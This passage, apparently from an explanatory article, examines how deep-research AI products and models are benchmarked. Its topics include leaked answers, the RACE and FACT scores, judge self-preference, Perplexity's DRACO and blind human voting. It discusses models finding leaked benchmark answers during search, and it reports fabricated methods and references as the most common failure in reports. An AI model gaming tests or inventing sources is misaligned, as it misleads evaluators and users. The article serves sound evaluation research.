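| Filters | Limited or missing | Usually whole sites only | Any page or passage |
| Review of pages read | Only if the company shows them | Partly, from a list of addresses | Yes |
| Private questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen corpus | Rarely | No, since it replaces native search | Yes |

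Private and fresh questions are the only remedies here that work equally well for every kind of system, so they are best for comparing products with models. But private questions may not stay private, because the company behind a product receives every question typed into it. Han and colleagues also warn that publishing an agent's search logs can spread the test further.

Fresh questions are safe only until somebody posts the answers, so evaluators have to keep writing new ones. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses facts from the last 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, models with search tools scored about 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, although people found the two about equally hard. The article attributes the drop to the loss of memorized answers, not to leaked answers found while searching. Fresh questions guard against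 both memorized and leaked answers, but a drop in scores can't show how much each contributed.

A frozen corpus gives the strongest protection if its builders keep copies of the benchmark out of it. It works best in an evaluator's own harness. For products that can't use a frozen corpus, an evaluator can drop the questions most likely to leak, as FutureSearch did for the commercial tools it tested.

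Researchers disagree about the value of telling the model not to look for the answers. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommend clear rules in the prompt, alongside transcript reviews. Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a safeguard, because they work only if the system being tested obeys them. Both positions are reasonable. A rule is easy to add, can be used in any product that accepts a prompt, and makes violations easier to identify, but an evaluator still needs the transcript to find out whether the model followed it.

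If a product shows no transcript, the evaluator can at least report that it is missing. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an entry, which is more accurate than letting readers assume that no leaks occurred.

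## Human votes and graded reports

A request for a report has no single correct answer that could leak onto the web, but this also makes the report harder to grade. An evaluator can check a list of films against the correct list, whereas two reports on the future of an industry may cover different topics and both be useful, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each strength.

Comparing a product with a model is even harder, because the model may answer in a few paragraphs unless the evaluator asks for a report. A grader who rewards coverage will then favor the product.

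### How DeepResearch Bench grades a report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them into 22 subjects. Experts then wrote 100 new tasks with the same mix of subjects, half in English and half in Chinese.

The score for report quality, called RACE, comes from a judge model in four steps:

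1. The judge decides how much comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability should count for the task.
2. It writes specific criteria under each heading and gives each one a weight.
3. It reads the report beside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
4. A program adds up the weighted scores of the two reports and combines the totals:

$$\text{RACE}=100\times\frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}}+S_{\text{reference}}}$$

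A report as good as the reference scores 50, and one that earns two-thirds of the reference's marks scores 40. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time gave nearly every report high marks.

A second method, FACT, checks the citations. A judge model lists each claim with the web address cited for it and merges duplicates. It then reads the cited page and decides whether the page supports the claim. Claims without a citation don't affect the score.

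Du and colleagues rank products and models with search in separate groups. This table combines the main entries from both:

| System | Type | RACE | Citation accuracy (%) | Supported citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | Product | 48.88 | 81.44 | 111.21 |
| OpenAI deep research | Product | 46.98 | 77.96 | 40.79 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Product | 42.25 | 90.24 | 31.26 |
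| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | Model | 40.67 | 93.68 | 32.48 |
| Grok Deeper Search | Product | 40.24 | 83.59 | 8.15 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | Model | 40.22 | 39.36 | 8.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | Model | 35.12 | 81.81 | 32.88 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | Model | 33.46 | 87.83 | 4.42 |

Three products beat every model, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly beat Grok's product. Du and colleagues suggest that Claude did well because it could search several times, which implies that at least some of the other models couldn't.

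Google's product scored 13.8 points higher than the model it ran on. Their citations were about equally accurate, but the product provided more than three times as many supported citations. Its lead combines the effects of extra research and extra writing.

### A Gemini reference and a Gemini judge

Gemini Deep Research wrote the reference reports, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it ran on. The judge was therefore comparing new reports from Google's product with earlier ones from the same product.

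Even slight favoritism by the judge could decide first place. Suppose Google's product, OpenAI's product and the reference all deserve 8 out of 10, but the judge adds half a point to anything Gemini wrote, including the reference. Google's product then scores 8.5/(8.5+8.5), or 50.0, and OpenAI's scores 8/(8+8.5), or 48.5. That 1.5-point gap would account for most of Google's actual 1.9-point lead. With a reference Gemini didn't write, the scores would be 51.5 and 50.0, so the gap would remain. In this example, the choice of reference matters only if the judge also rewards reports for resembling it.

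Du and colleagues measured how often each of four possible judges agreed with human experts about which of two reports was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 71.3% of pairs, o4-mini on 70.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 70.8% and o3 on 68.1%. The experts agreed with one another on only 68.4%. Gemini was therefore a reasonable choice, but these figures don't show whether its mistakes tended to favor Google.

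The judge's average scores for each system had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts' averages, which would be unlikely if a large bias had led the judge to rate Gemini far higher than people did. But this comparison covered only four systems and only the Chinese tasks. All four were apparently products, so it can't show whether people would penalize a model's shorter answer as heavily as the judge did.

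*DeepResearch Bench* uses a Gemini model as its judge, but Google did not stay in first place for long. By November 2025, according to a copy of the project page, systems from CellCog, Salesforce and Thinkdepth.ai had taken the top places, though some of them may run on Gemini models.

In May 2026 the maintainers replaced the judge with GPT-5.5, because Google was about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *DeepResearch Bench* page reports that GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 73.0% of pairs, slightly more often than the old judge did, although the correlation between average scores fell to 0.90. The maintainers planned to regrade the original reports and keep a separate leaderboard for the new judge. Comparing the two judges' scores for the same reports would be a good test of favoritism toward Gemini.

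The new judge may have its own bias. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), a test of educational explanations, a Gemini judge scored Gemini's work 9.2 points higher than a GPT-5 judge did. The GPT-5 judge scored its own work 20.6 points higher than the Gemini judge did. The two differed by only 2.4 points on a third company's model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge it tested on medical answers favored its own answers, and that the two GPT judges did so most.

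However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind grading once the analysis accounted for differences in quality. Self-preference seems to depend on the judge, the task and how researchers measure it, so an evaluator has to test for it on the reports being graded.

### The same reports under different graders

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, turned the same 100 tasks into a benchmark called FINDER. The team considered the original prompts too brief. Seven experts expanded them, specifying the length, scope and format, and made sure that every prompt asked for a report. The team kept RACE, FACT and the Gemini references, and added 419 checklist items. These are six of the 13 entries:

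| System | RACE | Citation accuracy (%) | Supported citations per task | Checklist passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.95 | 57.09 | 48.38 | 63.01 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.28 | – | – | 66.59 |
| o3 Deep Research | 46.25 | 65.98 | 76.58 | 57.52 |
| MiroFlow, English | 42.20 | 22.73 | 2.00 | 72.19 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 41.62 | 5.25 | 29.31 | 51.55 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.06 | 18.18 | 2.75 | 67.54 |

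Gemini Deep Research scores highest on RACE, o3 Deep Research on citation accuracy, and MiroFlow, an open-source harness, on the checklist. Tongyi DeepResearch has the lowest RACE score of all 13 entries but the second-highest checklist score. A plain report that does what the user asked can pass most of a checklist and still score poorly against a polished report from Google.

The citation results also changed between the two benchmarks. Google's product fell from 111 supported citations per task on the original tasks to 48 on the revised ones, while OpenAI's rose from 41 to 77. Perplexity's citation accuracy fell from 90% to 5%. The OPPO team thinks its stricter prompts probably lowered the citation scores, but Perplexity's drop is so large that it looks more like a fault in extracting or opening its links.

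The team also classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. The most common kind, at 19%, was professional-looking fabrication, such as invented methods or references. A judge that reads only the finished text could mistake this for expertise.

Du's group has since replaced the Gemini references in a follow-up test, *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), which has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria drawn from reports by human experts. Some results hold up under this kind of change. For example, Huang and colleagues note that OpenAI's product beats Qwen's both on that test and on their own DRBench Pro.

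### Perplexity's test of its own product

Google's product came first on Google's own test, DeepSearchQA, and Perplexity's came first on its own, *DRACO* (2026). Perplexity had a good reason to write a test, because it could draw on tens of millions of real requests. *DRACO*'s 100 tasks follow the mix of subjects on Perplexity's service, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. They are more relevant than BrowseComp's puzzles to a buyer with similar questions.

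A language model rewrote the users' requests to remove personal details and make them more specific, so the finished tasks are less natural than the originals. One user's string of keywords about industrial automation became a four-part question about Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with preferred sources and an appendix of links. Perplexity chose what to add by studying which requests had worked well on its own product, so the rewriting may suit that product. According to the paper, the rewriting may also over-specify the tasks.

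Two other choices probably lowered Perplexity's score more than its rivals' scores, much as the selection of BrowseComp's questions affected OpenAI. First, Perplexity sampled requests from users who had shown dissatisfaction, often with a thumbs-down. These users were unhappy with Perplexity in particular, although an article from Harvard describes the requests as tasks where AI systems tend to struggle. Second, experts reconsidered a task's grading criteria whenever Perplexity's product scored above 90%, which happened for about 45% of tasks.

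Perplexity ran its live product with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 as the base model. It called Google's and OpenAI's products through their APIs, using OpenAI versions from June 2025. It also ran the two Opus models with native search, code execution and its own prompts. Gemini 3 Pro graded each report on about 39 criteria, roughly half of them factual, and two other judges then graded the same systems. The scores are percentages:

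| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 | 8,807 |
| Perplexity, Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 14,314 |
| Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 | 8,143 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 | 22,066 |
| o3 Deep Research | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 | 24,944 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 | 6,174 |
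| o4-mini Deep Research | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 | 12,615 |

The two Opus pairs are the most informative comparisons because each pair shares a base model. With Gemini as judge, Perplexity's product scores 10.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 and 20.5 points higher than Opus 4.5. Length explains little of the first gap, since the two systems had similar amounts of output and input (779,000 input tokens against 691,000). It may explain part of the second, since Perplexity's product generated more than twice as many output tokens as Opus 4.5.

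Perplexity led Opus 4.6 by 16.5 points on presentation, its largest advantage, and by 10.0 points on factual accuracy. This is good evidence that Perplexity's harness helped Claude on the kinds of requests that Perplexity receives. It is weaker evidence of how the products rank on other work, and OpenAI's entries were old.

Perplexity's product with Opus 4.6 came first with all three judges, but its lead over Opus 4.6 with native search fell to 5.4 points with Sonnet as judge. Whether the o3 Deep Research product ranks above the Opus 4.5 model depends on the judge, an exception to the stable order the paper claims. In the paper's own figures, the product scores 5.4 points higher than the model with Gemini as judge and 9.3 points lower with Sonnet.

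Opus 4.6 leads Google's product by 0.8 points when Gemini is the judge, 4.9 when GPT-5.2 is and 8.7 when Sonnet is. This could be because judges favor their own model families, as Gemini and Claude judges did in *Caesar* (2026), a study of web-exploring agents. But the gap between Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o3 product was also smallest with the Gemini judge, which may have favored something Google's and OpenAI's products share, such as longer reports, rather than Google's writing.

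The published margins of error, 0.2 to 0.4 points, account only for variation between repeated gradings. They don't account for the choice of tasks, so a 0.8-point gap is very weak evidence that one system is better than another.

### What people preferred

*Deep Research Comparator* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, collected votes from people through a platform that sends each person's question to two unnamed agents. The person reads both reports and votes for the better one, and can also vote up or down on individual steps and highlighted passages.

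In a trial, 17 students and researchers compared three agents on 176 queries. The researchers also had a judge model score the agents on a separate benchmark:

| Agent | Score from votes | Judge: clarity | Judge: insight | Steps upvoted | Passages upvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1135 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 75% | 89% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1087 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 91% | 90% |
| Simple DeepResearch | 1000 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 90% | 79% |

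Two headings in the paper's table of vote counts appear to be swapped, because the totals match the paper's text only if the headings are switched. The last column uses the switched headings.

The score from votes uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a rating $R$. On the scale that such rankings usually use, agent A beats agent B with probability

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

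GPT Researcher's 48-point lead over Perplexity's product means that people would prefer it about 57% of the time. With roughly 60 votes for each pair of agents, that lead could easily be due to chance.

People and the judge ranked the agents in the same order, but this is weak evidence that a judge can replace people, because three agents can be ranked in only six ways and their clarity scores are within half a point of each other. People also disagreed among themselves. On four questions that several people answered, most voters preferred GPT Researcher to Perplexity's product, but GPT Researcher only tied with the lowest-ranked agent on three of them.

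GPT Researcher is an open-source harness running OpenAI models, and Simple DeepResearch is a basic harness running Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the trial didn't compare a product with its own model. Simple DeepResearch also searched a stored collection of web pages, so its low score may partly reflect its search tool.

### What blind voting leaves uncontrolled

Hiding the names stops voters from rewarding a brand they trust. Names can influence judge models too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that labels bias these models in both directions. But voters may still recognize a system without its name. Deep Research Comparator showed voters each agent's steps, which differed in style and detail, so a regular Perplexity user might have recognized the product.

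Voters who don't know which system wrote a report can still see its length and format. Headings, tables and dozens of links make a report look thorough, and a voter in a hurry may not open the links. If the deep-research agent writes such reports by default and the reasoning model doesn't, the vote partly measures their default styles.

It is hard to tell from ordinary scores how much judges reward length. In *Caesar*, the correlation between answer length and score was 0.47 across all agents but −0.13 among the deep-research agents. *Caesar* concludes that deep-research agents write answers that are both longer and better. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if judges penalized very short answers and otherwise cared little about length. In that case, the bias would mainly affect comparisons between deep-research agents and reasoning models.

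Asking the same system for a short report and a long one on each question gives better evidence, because the system's ability stays the same.

An evaluator who already has votes can adjust them for length by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Here $\theta$ is an agent's strength apart from length, $L$ is the length of its report, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly voters favor longer reports. Suppose a product wins 65% of votes against a model and its reports are three times as long. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, the product would win only about 55% of votes at equal length. This adjustment can overcorrect when a report is longer because the system found more.

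Votes give a cleaner comparison when the reports look alike. The evaluator would ask the product and its base model for reports of the same length, put both into the same plain template and hide the steps each system took. Experts would check the facts and citations separately, since readers can't tell from a well-written report whether its sources exist.
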